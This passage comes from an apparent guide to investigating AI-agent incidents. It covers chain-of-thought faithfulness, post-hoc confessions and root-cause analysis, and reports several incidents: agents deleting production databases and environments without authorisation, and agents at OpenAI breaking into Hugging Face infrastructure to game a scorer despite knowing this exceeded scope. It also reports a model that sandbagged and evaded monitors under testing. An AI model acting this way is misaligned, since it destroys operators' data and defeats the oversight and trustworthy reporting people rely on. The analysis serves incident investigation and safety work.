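Suppose the chain of thought contains the line "order number is optional, leave blank". The model wrote this line before the tool call and had it in context when generating the call, so the line may have helped cause the call. It also can't be a reaction to questions about the incident, which hadn't happened yet.

When the team asks the agent why it made the call, the scaffold adds the question to the end of the transcript and sends everything to the model, which generates a new answer as it would for any other question. The answer depends on the transcript, the wording of the question and what the model learned in training about how people explain mistakes. It may be right, but nothing in this process ensures that it matches what caused the call.

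The agent may repeat what a question assumes. If the team asks "Why did you ignore the €100 limit?", the agent will probably apologise for ignoring the limit, even if it had meant to refund only €40. If the team asks "Did the tool lose the order number?", the agent may well agree that it did. A manager who saw only the answers would look for the fault in the agent after the first and in the tool after the second.

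The team could also give the transcript to a different model and tell it that it made the call. That model would probably write a similar apology with the same details, even though it hadn't made the call. An explanation like this adds little to what the team could read in the transcript.

An agent also can't report what has dropped out of its context. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines the July incident at OpenAI, describes an agent that found messages it had written but did not remember sending, because a container reset had wiped that stretch of its activity. If somebody had asked whether it sent them, the agent could have said no in good faith.

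### The PocketOS "confession"

After the deletion at PocketOS, the company asked the agent to explain itself. The reply is the most quoted part of the incident, and Crane put it in the title of his post. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) prints the reply and remarks that, surprisingly, the agent did not hallucinate. Checking this requires comparing the reply with other records, which cover only some of its claims.

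| Claim in the confession | What could check it |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked it to delete anything | The user's messages |
| Its system rules forbid destructive git commands unless the user requests them | The system prompt |
| It did not check whether environments shared the volume | The log of tool calls before the deletion |
| It did not read Railway's documentation | The same log, including any pages it fetched |
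| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Nothing directly; reasoning from before the call could support it |
| It deleted the volume to "fix" the credential mismatch | The log could show that the mismatch came first, but not that it was the reason |
| It did not understand what it was doing | Nothing |

Even the agent's simplest claim, that nobody asked for a deletion, needs checking. Business Today reports that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources". If a user did give that command, the agent's claim is misleading. The magazine is probably wrong, because Crane's account contains no such command and Railway's engineer agrees with him that nobody requested the deletion. Settling the point would take the user's messages rather than the agent's confession.

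The agent's claims about motive are harder to use. Its confession gives two explanations. One is that it believed the deletion would stay inside staging, which would be an honest mistake about what the call would affect. The other is that it was determined to fix the mismatch by itself, which would be overeagerness. Both may be true, but an operator can't tell from the confession which mattered more.

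The agent also wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given. This is probably an exaggeration, since the one system rule it quoted covers only git commands. People tend to believe a confession because the person making it usually has something to lose. A model has no job or reputation to protect, and an apology is an easy way to answer an angry customer, so its admissions don't deserve that extra trust.

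The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to treat the details with caution, because some of them came from the chatbot. The most useful facts, about how the API, the backups and the token worked, did not come from it, and PocketOS could have established them even if the agent had never explained its reasons. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decisions.

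### Experiments with hints

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually led to the model's output. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they often introduce a cause themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a typical design. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The researchers then add a line before the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", always naming an option that the model had not chosen. If the model switches to the suggested option, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers look only at these cases and check whether the chain of thought reveals the hint's influence.

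This line of research goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that a chain of thought can leave out information that affected the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) summarises such findings as showing that a hint can shift a model's answers even if its reasoning never mentions the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether this also holds for reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and both often failed to mention the hints they had used. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites acknowledgement rates as low as 25% in cases where the hint changed the answer.

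A refund agent's prompt contains many things that could act as hints. A customer asking for a refund on a broken kettle might write that "the manager always approves these", and the agent might then issue a refund it would otherwise have refused. If the agent mentions only the broken kettle in its chain of thought, the retailer can't conclude that the remark had no effect.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even in response to naturally worded questions with no planted hints. Some models had a systematic bias towards certain answers and wrote arguments for them that never mentioned the bias. Others took clearly illogical shortcuts to simplify a problem. Models that reason at length before answering were more faithful than those that don't, but they still did both.

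### What changed in 2026

Two studies from March 2026 compared the chain of thought with the answer that follows it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. *Lie to Me* found a larger gap in some open models. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%.

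These percentages come from keyword searches, and *Lie to Me* treats its own as a rough guide to the size of the gap. But the gap is wide enough to matter to an operator that saves only what its agent tells customers. The retailer's chat log might contain a message about a refund, while the agent mentioned the missing order number only in reasoning that nobody saved.

These results don't show that models have become more candid since Anthropic's 25%, because the models, the hints and the ways of judging an acknowledgement all differ. In *Lie to Me*, 69.7% of cases counted as faithful under one method of judging the chains of thought and 82.6% under another. The two methods' results differed most on hints that appealed to the user's opinion or to consistency. In every family of models, the reasoning was less faithful about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking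 a rule. If that carries over to agents, pressure from a customer may be among the causes least likely to appear in the record.

The latest evidence about a leading commercial model comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The tests measured monitorability, which is related to faithfulness but not the same. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's definition of monitorability as the extent to which a chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. A chain of thought could leave out half of the model's reasons and still reveal that the model is about to use a stolen password. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

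Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. The system card calls the overall decrease in monitorability "substantial" (quoted in The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

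OpenAI notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Deliberate concealment is an unlikely explanation when a retailer's agent drops an order number. But an investigator who finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning learns less from that than they would with Sol. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

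Later models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' concern about looped Transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its work without producing text. The experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. They did not claim that the design necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

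### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

The hint experiments show that a chain of thought can be incomplete, but they don't show that what it does contain is false.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. For example, a professor's opinion that the answer is C might lead a model to look harder for arguments for C. If the model writes down the arguments it finds, the text describes steps that did lead to the answer, though not what prompted them. The paper also argues that searching the text for mentions of a hint can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no influence on it. Its experiments used small models with three to eight billion parameters, so they are limited evidence about the large models in commercial agents.

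*Thought Branches* suggests a method that can reveal more than a word search. Researchers have the model continue its reasoning many times from different points and observe how the final answers change. A hint might act at one identifiable sentence, or it might slightly bias many sentences, none of which looks wrong by itself. In the second case, someone could read the whole chain of thought carefully and still miss the cause.

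OpenAI also found, in 13 evaluations across 24 environments, that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports OpenAI's claim that such monitoring has helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour. The article also cites a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile". Astra's results a year later support the claim that it is fragile.

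An agent's written reasoning should be more informative when the task is difficult. A model can answer an easy question without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long plan to carry them out. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Leaving out an order number is one of those tasks, but the reasoning behind a break-in that takes days should be much more informative.

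### What the reasoning showed in the July incident

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research is the largest test so far of how far agents' own accounts of a real incident can be trusted. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026. They had about 1,300 mostly very long transcripts with the raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

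Hugging Face could not see the intruder's motive in its logs, but had inferred that the intruder wanted to cheat on a test. METR concluded from the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer, the program that grades the test, worked. Many of them already believed that their tasks were impossible, so they were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. METR used tools to examine 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour and detected an interest in the scorer in 97 of them. The tools also detected an interest in task solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21.

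The agents' reasoning also showed that they often knew they were exceeding their authorisation. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure exceeded the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR found no case where an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, but such concerns rarely changed what agents did. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six examples of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents sent an alert.

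The agents' chains of thought are much better evidence of what they knew than a confession would be, because the agents wrote them while deciding what to do, and nobody had asked whether they were breaking a rule. A search found no agents trying to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer, even though many wanted to mislead it in other ways. METR doesn't know why, but suggests that the agents may not have cared who read their reasoning because OpenAI tries not to train models on it.

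An agent's reasoning can be candid and still be wrong about the facts. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a solution obtained by cheating, and they spent days trying to get around this check, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. The agent that started the main message board thought that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that they had copied it. An investigator who relied only on the agents' reasoning would have been wrong about both the test and the origin of the message board.

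### The limits of METR's findings

The finding that agents knew they were out of scope rests on METR's check of only 10 to 30 transcripts, drawn at random from an early set of about 285. OpenAI had assembled that set by searching for signs of the intrusion. The check is convincing evidence that agents often recognised the boundary, but it doesn't establish what share of the roughly 700 attackers did.

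Three people couldn't read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR gives three reasons for caution:

- They made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist.
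- They tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis did not plainly call this malicious or deceptive, and a second analysis agent suggested that the first had been too harsh.
- They might have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack, where it had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted. METR noticed no lies but isn't confident that it would have.

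The records also had gaps and faults. METR tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages and found the exact action that produced each one in 93 cases. It estimates that its data covers a bit more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR also had to paraphrase many of the lines of reasoning it published, so readers can't rely on their exact wording.

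These limits matter more when an analysis agent reports that something rarely happened than when it reports a specific example. A researcher can check a line in which an attacker admits that it has no permission by opening the transcript. But confirming that attackers hardly ever thought about deceiving humans would require rereading all the transcripts, so METR says that its searches can't rule out stronger examples of deception.

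### A working rule

Investigators should use external records to establish what happened. The agent's chain of thought can help explain why, but they should use its post-hoc explanation only to decide what to check next.

A record that the agent could not edit takes precedence over the agent's own account. If the agent reports one refund and the payment provider lists 240, the correct count is 240.

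A line in the chain of thought is good evidence of what the agent took into account if it is specific, comes before the call and fits the other records. An omission is much weaker evidence. The agent may have remembered the €100 limit without mentioning it, and a customer's pressure may have affected the agent even if its reasoning never mentions that pressure.

The team should break a post-hoc explanation into separate claims, as in the PocketOS table, and look up those about messages, rules and tool calls. The incident report can include claims about belief or motive as the agent's statement, but not as the cause.

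If the team still wants to question the agent, it should first copy the evidence and then ask its questions in a copy of the session. "Describe what happened between the customer's message and your reply" is a better prompt than "Why did you break the refund rule?", because the wording doesn't imply that the agent broke the rule. The team should ask several times and keep every question and reply. If the replies conflict, they can't all be right, but agreement doesn't prove them right, because the model may just tend to repeat the same story.

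In the refund case, the line "order number is optional, leave blank" is strong evidence if the saved prompt contains the order number and the tool call doesn't. In that case, the agent had the number and left it out, apparently because it thought the tool didn't need it. If the saved prompt lacks the number, the agent never had it, and the team should find out where it was lost. If the agent explains a day later that it was "trying to be efficient", the team can record that explanation but should rely on the saved prompt.

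## Deciding whether the fault lay in the model, the policy or the tool

If the saved prompt does contain the order number, the agent had it and left it out. The retailer's managers will ask what was at fault, and the answer may depend on whom they ask. The agent's vendor can blame the retailer's unlimited key, the retailer can blame the vendor's refund tool, and both can blame the model.

### Where a fault can lie

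A model fault means the model had adequate instructions and information and still chose badly. If the refund tool's description warned that a call without an order number refunds the whole batch, and the model left the number out anyway, the model was at fault.

In a policy fault, the operator's rule was missing, contradicted another rule, or was written down but not enforced. The retailer's €100 limit appeared only in the agent's instructions, so nothing enforced it. A more obedient model would not have helped, because the agent was handling a €40 refund and the limit gave it no reason to stop.

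The fault lies in the tool if its interface, documentation or credential scope made the harmful call easy to make or was misleading about its effect. The refund tool fails on all three counts because leaving the order number blank turns one refund into 240, the description calls the number optional without explaining this, and the key permits any refund.

Faults can also lie in the scaffold or in the operator's organisation. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffold doesn't show it all the error messages. An organisation is at fault if, for example, it assigns nobody to check what an agent's key permits.

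Knowing where a fault lay doesn't establish who caused it. For example, the API key's scope counts as part of the tool, but the retailer chose that scope.

The model's share is the hardest to judge, because it depends on what the model had to work with:

| What the records show | Was the model at fault? |
|---|---|
| The tool's description warned that a blank number refunds the whole batch | Yes |
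| The description said only "optional" | Doubtful. The model followed the description, though it could have filled in the number anyway |
| The scaffold had cut the number out of the conversation | Not for leaving it out, but perhaps for not asking the customer |
| One instruction required order numbers and another forbade sending them to outside systems | Probably not. The policy contradicted itself |

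The rest of this example assumes that the description said only "optional". In that case, the model's omission helped cause the loss, but it is doubtful whether the omission counts as a fault.

### The case for a single root cause

Many teams look for one root cause so that an engineer with a week to spare knows what to fix first. A report that lists ten causes can also leave ten people each assuming that someone else will act. Some incidents do have one defect that is much more serious than the others, such as a tool that swaps the sender and recipient of every payment.

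The usual way to check a suspected cause is a counterfactual test. The investigator changes one factor, leaves everything else as it was, and asks whether the loss would still have happened. In the refund case:

- If the model had asked about the blank field, or filled in the number, the payment provider would have refunded €40.
- If software had enforced the €100 limit on the total, it would have blocked a request for €9,600.
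- If the tool had rejected calls without an order number, the model would have received an error and could have tried again.

Each change would have prevented the whole loss, so by this test the model, the policy and the tool each contained a cause. The test can't divide the blame between them, because crediting each change with the €9,560 it would have saved gives €28,680, three times what the retailer lost.

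Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, argues in *The Field Guide* that accidents have no root or primary cause but result from several factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". *Balancing Accountability and Learning*, a chapter of a book he co-wrote, uses nearly the same words. The refund case fits this description well, since either a safer tool or filling in the missing number would have prevented the harm.

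The counterfactual test can fail when two defects were each enough to cause the incident. Suppose the scaffold had removed the order number and the refund tool also had a bug that made it ignore order numbers. If only one defect were corrected, the whole batch would still have been refunded, so the test would wrongly rule out both. An investigator who suspects this has to test the two corrections together.

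The test also counts too many things as faults. The refunds would not have happened without the customer's message or the payment provider, but nobody would list either in a report as a fault.

Dekker also warns that broad psychological labels can give an illusion of understanding while hiding more than they explain. "The agent hallucinated" and "the agent was overeager" have the same weakness, because they describe the behaviour without identifying anything the retailer could change.

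### Choosing among the causes

Three considerations help to narrow the list.

One question is which norm a person or component broke. The customer's refund request was normal, but the tool broke a basic rule of safe design, that a missing value should never widen the scope of an action. An investigator should apply only norms that people could reasonably have known beforehand. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* lists hindsight bias among the common traps in accident analysis. The key's need for a cap is obvious after a loss of €9,560, so it is fairer to ask whether a careful retailer would have set one when it launched the agent. It probably would have, because the key could move money.

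The choice of cause also depends on who could have changed each factor. The retailer can replace the key today and ask its vendor to change the tool, but it can't retrain the model. The model developer can't see the key and would learn more by asking why its model leaves out information it has. Two investigators can therefore agree on all the facts and still name different causes.

It is most useful for the retailer to consider which change would prevent the most repeat incidents. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 refunds a month and, on average, omits the order number from one of them. A clearer instruction that prevented 90% of these omissions would still allow a bad batch about every ten months. A tool that rejected blank order numbers would prevent all of them, even if the retailer changed models.

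The retailer should also consider incidents that are similar but not identical:

| Change | Another missing order number | One €900 refund without a supervisor | A thief with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions | Prevents most | May prevent it | No effect |
| Tool rejects blank order numbers | Prevents all | No effect | No effect |
| Software enforces the €100 limit on the total | Blocks any batch above €100 | Prevents it | No effect if the thief bypasses the software |
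| Payment provider caps the key's total refunds per hour | Limits the loss | Prevents it only if the cap is below €900 | Limits the loss |

A €100 cap on each refund would have let all 240 through, because each was for €40. Software also has to wait until the tool has filled in the batch before checking the total.

The retailer could sensibly start by rejecting blanks and capping the key, since both changes probably take little work and they cover different failures. It can then work on the instructions without having to rely on them.

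### Cause, responsibility and liability

A cause is something that made a difference to what happened. Responsibility belongs to people or organisations that could and should have acted differently. Legal liability determines who has to pay, and it depends on contracts and statutes as well as conduct.

The cause of an error, responsibility for it and liability for the loss can lie with different parties. The model's omission was a cause, but a model can't be liable for the €9,560. The vendor may be responsible for an unsafe default, while its contract limits what it owes the retailer to one month's fees. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a policy, and it did not need to settle whether the model or its instructions had produced the error.

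An investigation suffers if its participants treat what failed and who should pay as one question. The vendor holds records the retailer needs, and it will be slower to share them if they will be used to decide who pays. *Balancing Accountability and Learning* advises organisations to move beyond blame, which focuses on the supposed defects of individuals. The retailer can follow that advice and still hold people to account in a narrower sense. Its report should name who will fix each fault and by when, and leave the question of payment to the lawyers.

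### What aviation contributes

Aviation investigators faced a similar problem when reports kept ending with "pilot error". *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets out a system known as HFACS that sorts causes into four levels. According to *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann and Shappell, 2001), HFACS began in the US military and builds on the psychologist James Reason's distinction between active failures, which happen right before the accident, and latent failures, which are weaknesses that may have existed for years without doing any harm.

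HFACS was designed for people, but the refund case fits its levels fairly easily:

- The unsafe act is the call without an order number.
- A precondition for it is the description that calls the number optional.
- Unsafe supervision covers the manager who approved an agent with an unlimited key.
- Organisational influences might include a rush to launch before the Christmas sales.

Ezell and colleagues drew on methods like HFACS for their framework, which has three kinds of factor. System factors are parts of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompts and scaffolding. They can cause whole classes of incidents. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up a supposed white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

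Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available in a particular situation. In one of the paper's examples, a support agent looks up customers' order histories through an API. The API sometimes rejects a request because the agent has made too many, and the agent then gives generic advice. An investigator who looked only at the bad advice might blame the model.

Cognitive errors come closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. They use these as names for visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does. The refund call could involve any of the four:

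- Observation: the agent overlooked the order number in the customer's message.
- Understanding: it took "optional" to mean that the tool would find the right order by itself.
- Decision-making: it considered asking the customer and went ahead without doing so.
- Action execution: it planned to include the number but produced a call without it.

The line "order number is optional, leave blank" suggests that the agent misunderstood the tool, and makes it less likely that it overlooked the number or made a slip in writing the call. A clearer tool description would help prevent a misunderstanding but would do little to prevent a slip.

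Their categories correspond only roughly to the five places where a fault can lie:

| Fault | Closest category in Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Model | Cognitive errors, along with the training data and learning methods behind them |
| Policy | System prompts and task definition; scaffolding if software should have enforced the rule |
| Tool | Tools, including excessive access; information, if the documentation is unclear |
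| Scaffold | Scaffolding |
| Organisation | No category of its own |

A cognitive error isn't always a model fault, because a model fault by definition requires that the agent had adequate information. If the agent misunderstood the tool because its description was misleading, Ezell and colleagues would record both a cognitive error and a contextual factor. An investigator who stopped at "cognitive error: understanding" would replace the model without correcting the misleading description.

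The lack of a category for the organisation matters more. Neither the system factors, which include design choices, nor the contextual factors specifically cover a retailer that never assigned anyone to review keys. Two of the four levels in HFACS cover supervision and the organisation, and investigators of agent incidents would benefit from borrowing them.

Ezell and colleagues accept that their categories overlap and want investigators to use whichever helps them find a remedy. They also cite an objection to coarse classification, which is that it can hide different causes. For example, a database can record two accidents with the same self-driving car as collisions, although one began when another vehicle braked unexpectedly and the other when the car misread a stop sign. The label "AI agent issued wrong refunds" would be just as uninformative about the cause.

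### Leveson's objection to the chain

Ezell and colleagues describe an incident as the end of a "chain of causes". Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects that view. Her *CAST Handbook* (2019) explains a method called Causal Analysis based on System Theory. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?* summarises the handbook.

The investigator chooses where the causal chain starts. The retailer could trace the refunds back to the blank field, the tool's default, the engineer who wrote it or the deadline that engineer was working to, and any of these could become the "root" if the investigator stopped there. The MIT notes call the temptation to settle on a single cause "root cause seduction". Doing so gives an illusion of control, and the organisation fixes one symptom after another while the process that produces them stays in place. The notes add that investigators will almost always find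 operator error, flawed management decisions and flaws in the physical design. An investigator who looks for only one of these will probably find it and stop.

Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A person or component has to keep the system within safe limits, and needs accurate information about the system to do so. An investigator using CAST draws a diagram of the people and components responsible for this control, showing the instructions passed down and the information sent back up. The investigator then asks why each one's actions seemed reasonable at the time and why the controls as a whole failed.

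In the refund case, the retailer relied on a supervisor to control large refunds. But the supervisor heard about a refund only if the agent asked for approval, and the agent asked only if it expected the refund to exceed €100. The control therefore depended on the agent's estimate, and failed whenever the agent underestimated a large refund as €100 or less. An investigator who traces the chain of events from the blank field could easily miss this, because the supervisor took no part in those events.

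The approach also suits incidents in which every part works as designed but the combination is dangerous. In this case, the tool filled in the batch as its code required, and the payment provider correctly checked a valid key.

A CAST analysis takes more work than listing causes, and a small shop won't draw a control diagram for every wrong refund. But the shop could at least ask, for each rule its agent has to follow, who would find out if the agent broke it.

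### PocketOS: two readings of one deletion

PocketOS's founder, Crane, and its hosting provider, Railway, each published an account of what caused the database deletion. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the backup design. He stresses that PocketOS was running the most capable model on the market with explicit safety rules, so no vendor could tell him to buy a better one. Cursor promised in its documentation that guardrails can stop commands from destroying production systems, but the command still went through. He concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the token system and the API. He leaves the model's responsibility for a later article.

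Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, puts more weight on the agent's decision that a deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. He argues that an agent's interpretation of its task can drift, and that agents often lack a person's sense of the difference between staging and production. He also concedes that Railway's tokens and API had weaknesses.

The investigator can resolve some of their disagreement by deciding whether to explain the deletion, which took seconds, or the outage, which lasted about two days. The two harms have partly different causes.

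| Change | Would the agent have deleted the volume? | Would the outage have lasted two days? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks the user first | Almost certainly not | No |
| Cursor holds the command until a person approves it | Probably not | Probably not |
| The token works only in staging | No | No |
| Railway's API asks for the volume's name as confirmation | Possibly, since an agent can type a name | Possibly |
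| API deletions take effect after 48 hours | It would have scheduled the deletion | No, since Crane noticed within minutes |
| PocketOS keeps a nightly backup with another company | Yes | Probably not, though it might have lost up to a day's data |

The model was probably at fault. Nobody had asked for a deletion, the token came from a file unrelated to the task, and the agent could have asked before doing something irreversible. These facts are enough to call the choice bad without relying on the agent's confession. This conclusion is provisional because Crane published the confession and the command but not the full trace, which might show that the agent was given misleading information about the volume.

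The policy was also at fault, because the rule against destructive commands mentioned only git and was written in a prompt. Crane and Techzine both conclude that safety rules in prompts and configuration files don't work as enforceable controls. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains why Cursor's guardrails failed. The guardrails may have been designed to catch familiar destructive commands, whereas this deletion was inside an ordinary web request.

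The tool fault is the best documented, because Railway concedes most of it. Abdelwahab says the company's philosophy is that "every action is undo-able", and deletions through the API violated that principle. Scripts did rely on the API to carry out their requests, but a script that deletes a volume can usually tolerate a delay before the data is permanently erased.

Crane's account leaves out his own company's part in the loss. PocketOS kept a powerful token where the agent could read it, and its latest usable independent backup was three months old. Crane didn't know how powerful the token was, which largely excuses leaving it within the agent's reach but doesn't excuse the outdated backup. He also goes too far in calling the loss "inevitable", since the agent could have asked a question.

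Railway's 48-hour delay is the best single change for preventing a repeat. It protects every customer against a mistaken deletion by an agent, a script or an employee. It would not help a customer whose agent copied the database to a public website, so the token and the agent's readiness to use it still need attention.

### Amazon and Kiro

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an interruption involving its own coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026. According to Reuters' summary of the report, *Amazon's cloud was hit by two outages involving AI tools in December* (2026), the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes engineers had allowed Kiro to make. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, and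 that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon objected strongly and attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting.

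The newspaper reported a second incident, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer. In its post, Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two sides agree on more about the December event than their headlines suggest. Both accounts include AI tools and an engineer with too much access, although Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". They disagree mainly about which of the two to call the cause.

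By the counterfactual test, the model, the policy and the tool all contributed to the interruption. A narrower role would have stopped Kiro from deleting the environment. A second engineer reviewing the plan would probably have objected. If Kiro had repaired the environment instead of deleting it, there would have been no interruption, whatever access the engineer had.

Amazon mainly argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual action. That is a good reason to fix the permissions first, since a narrower role protects against mistakes by people, scripts and agents. But it doesn't show that the agent's decision made no difference. Gizmodo objected that a person could have made the same error but didn't. It would be more useful to know how often engineers with the same access delete a live environment when they have a problem to fix. If they almost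 never do, the agent added a risk of its own. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is relevant, but its statements give no figures.

Calling the cause "user error" also leaves unclear who made the error. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* quotes a statement in which Amazon said the root cause was an engineer using a role that was too broad. The engineer who used the role may not be the person who configured it. The Financial Times reported that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people running them, and that the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that such changes would normally require. If that is right, there was a policy fault as well. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests that one careless user was not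 the whole problem.

Neither side has published enough to determine whether Kiro's model was at fault. That depends on the task, what Kiro could see of the environment, and whether the engineer approved the deletion. If Kiro showed the engineer a plan to delete a live environment and the engineer accepted it, the engineer bears much of the responsibility. If somebody had turned off approval requests, the investigator should ask who allowed that on a production system.

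### Labels that suit the speaker

Companies may choose whichever label is least damaging to them. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells agentic tools to AWS customers, so stories about outages caused by AI are especially unwelcome. Crane blames his suppliers and says he has contacted lawyers. Railway titled its account "Your AI wants to nuke your database", and it has an interest in not looking like a company that loses databases.

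A second dispute at Amazon strengthens the suspicion. After several outages on the company's retail website in March 2026, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, someone deleted this reference before the meeting the document was written for (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In the same statement, it said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

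That explanation contradicts the label. The tool passed on bad information from the wiki, the engineer acted on it, and Amazon also admits that its systems let the error spread further than it should have. The newsletter Last Week in AWS mocked the distinction between an AI that writes bad code and one that gives bad advice. Amazon does have a fair complaint about accuracy. It says no AI-written code was involved in any of the incidents, and that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. The deletion from the document may also have corrected an error in the draft.

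*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website and years of course data while using Claude Code, then recovered the data with help from AWS support. A setup mistake on his new laptop had led the automation to misidentify which systems were real and which were safe to delete. Grigorev took the blame himself, writing that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it both plan and carry out the changes. His reading is convincing, because acting on false information about what is live doesn't count as a model fault unless the agent had an obvious way to check.

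In the Replit case, the supplier accepted the blame. Masad could have argued that his customer should have kept development and production apart, but Fortune quotes him writing that such a deletion "should never be possible". An apology can also be good business, so this isn't proof of candour, but it shows that a speaker's interests don't fully determine where they place the fault.

A self-serving explanation can still be true. The Amazon engineer's access was too broad, and the Railway customer's token gave too much access. An investigator should accept such claims where the records support them, and then look for what the speaker left out.

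A company's repairs are often more informative than its statements. Amazon added peer review and Railway delayed its deletions, which suggests that each company saw a weakness on its own side, whatever it said publicly. But repairs are also biased evidence of the cause, because a company can only change what it controls. Railway can't retrain Claude, so its choice of remedy is no evidence that the model was blameless.

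The retailer can avoid much of this argument by keeping "model error" and "user error" out of its report. It could instead write, "The tool refunds the whole batch if the order number is blank. If it had rejected the call, the other 239 customers would not have received refunds." The vendor may dislike this wording, but it can check how the tool behaves by sending a blank order number to a test copy.

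## Testing a suspected cause by replay and by automated analysis

Sending a blank order number to a test copy of the refund tool shows how the tool handles it. A single test shows much less about the model, which may leave the number out on one run and fill it in on the next. To learn whether the word "optional" in the tool's description led to the blank field, the team needs to do a replay, running the agent repeatedly from a recorded point with simulated tools and counting how often it makes the same call.

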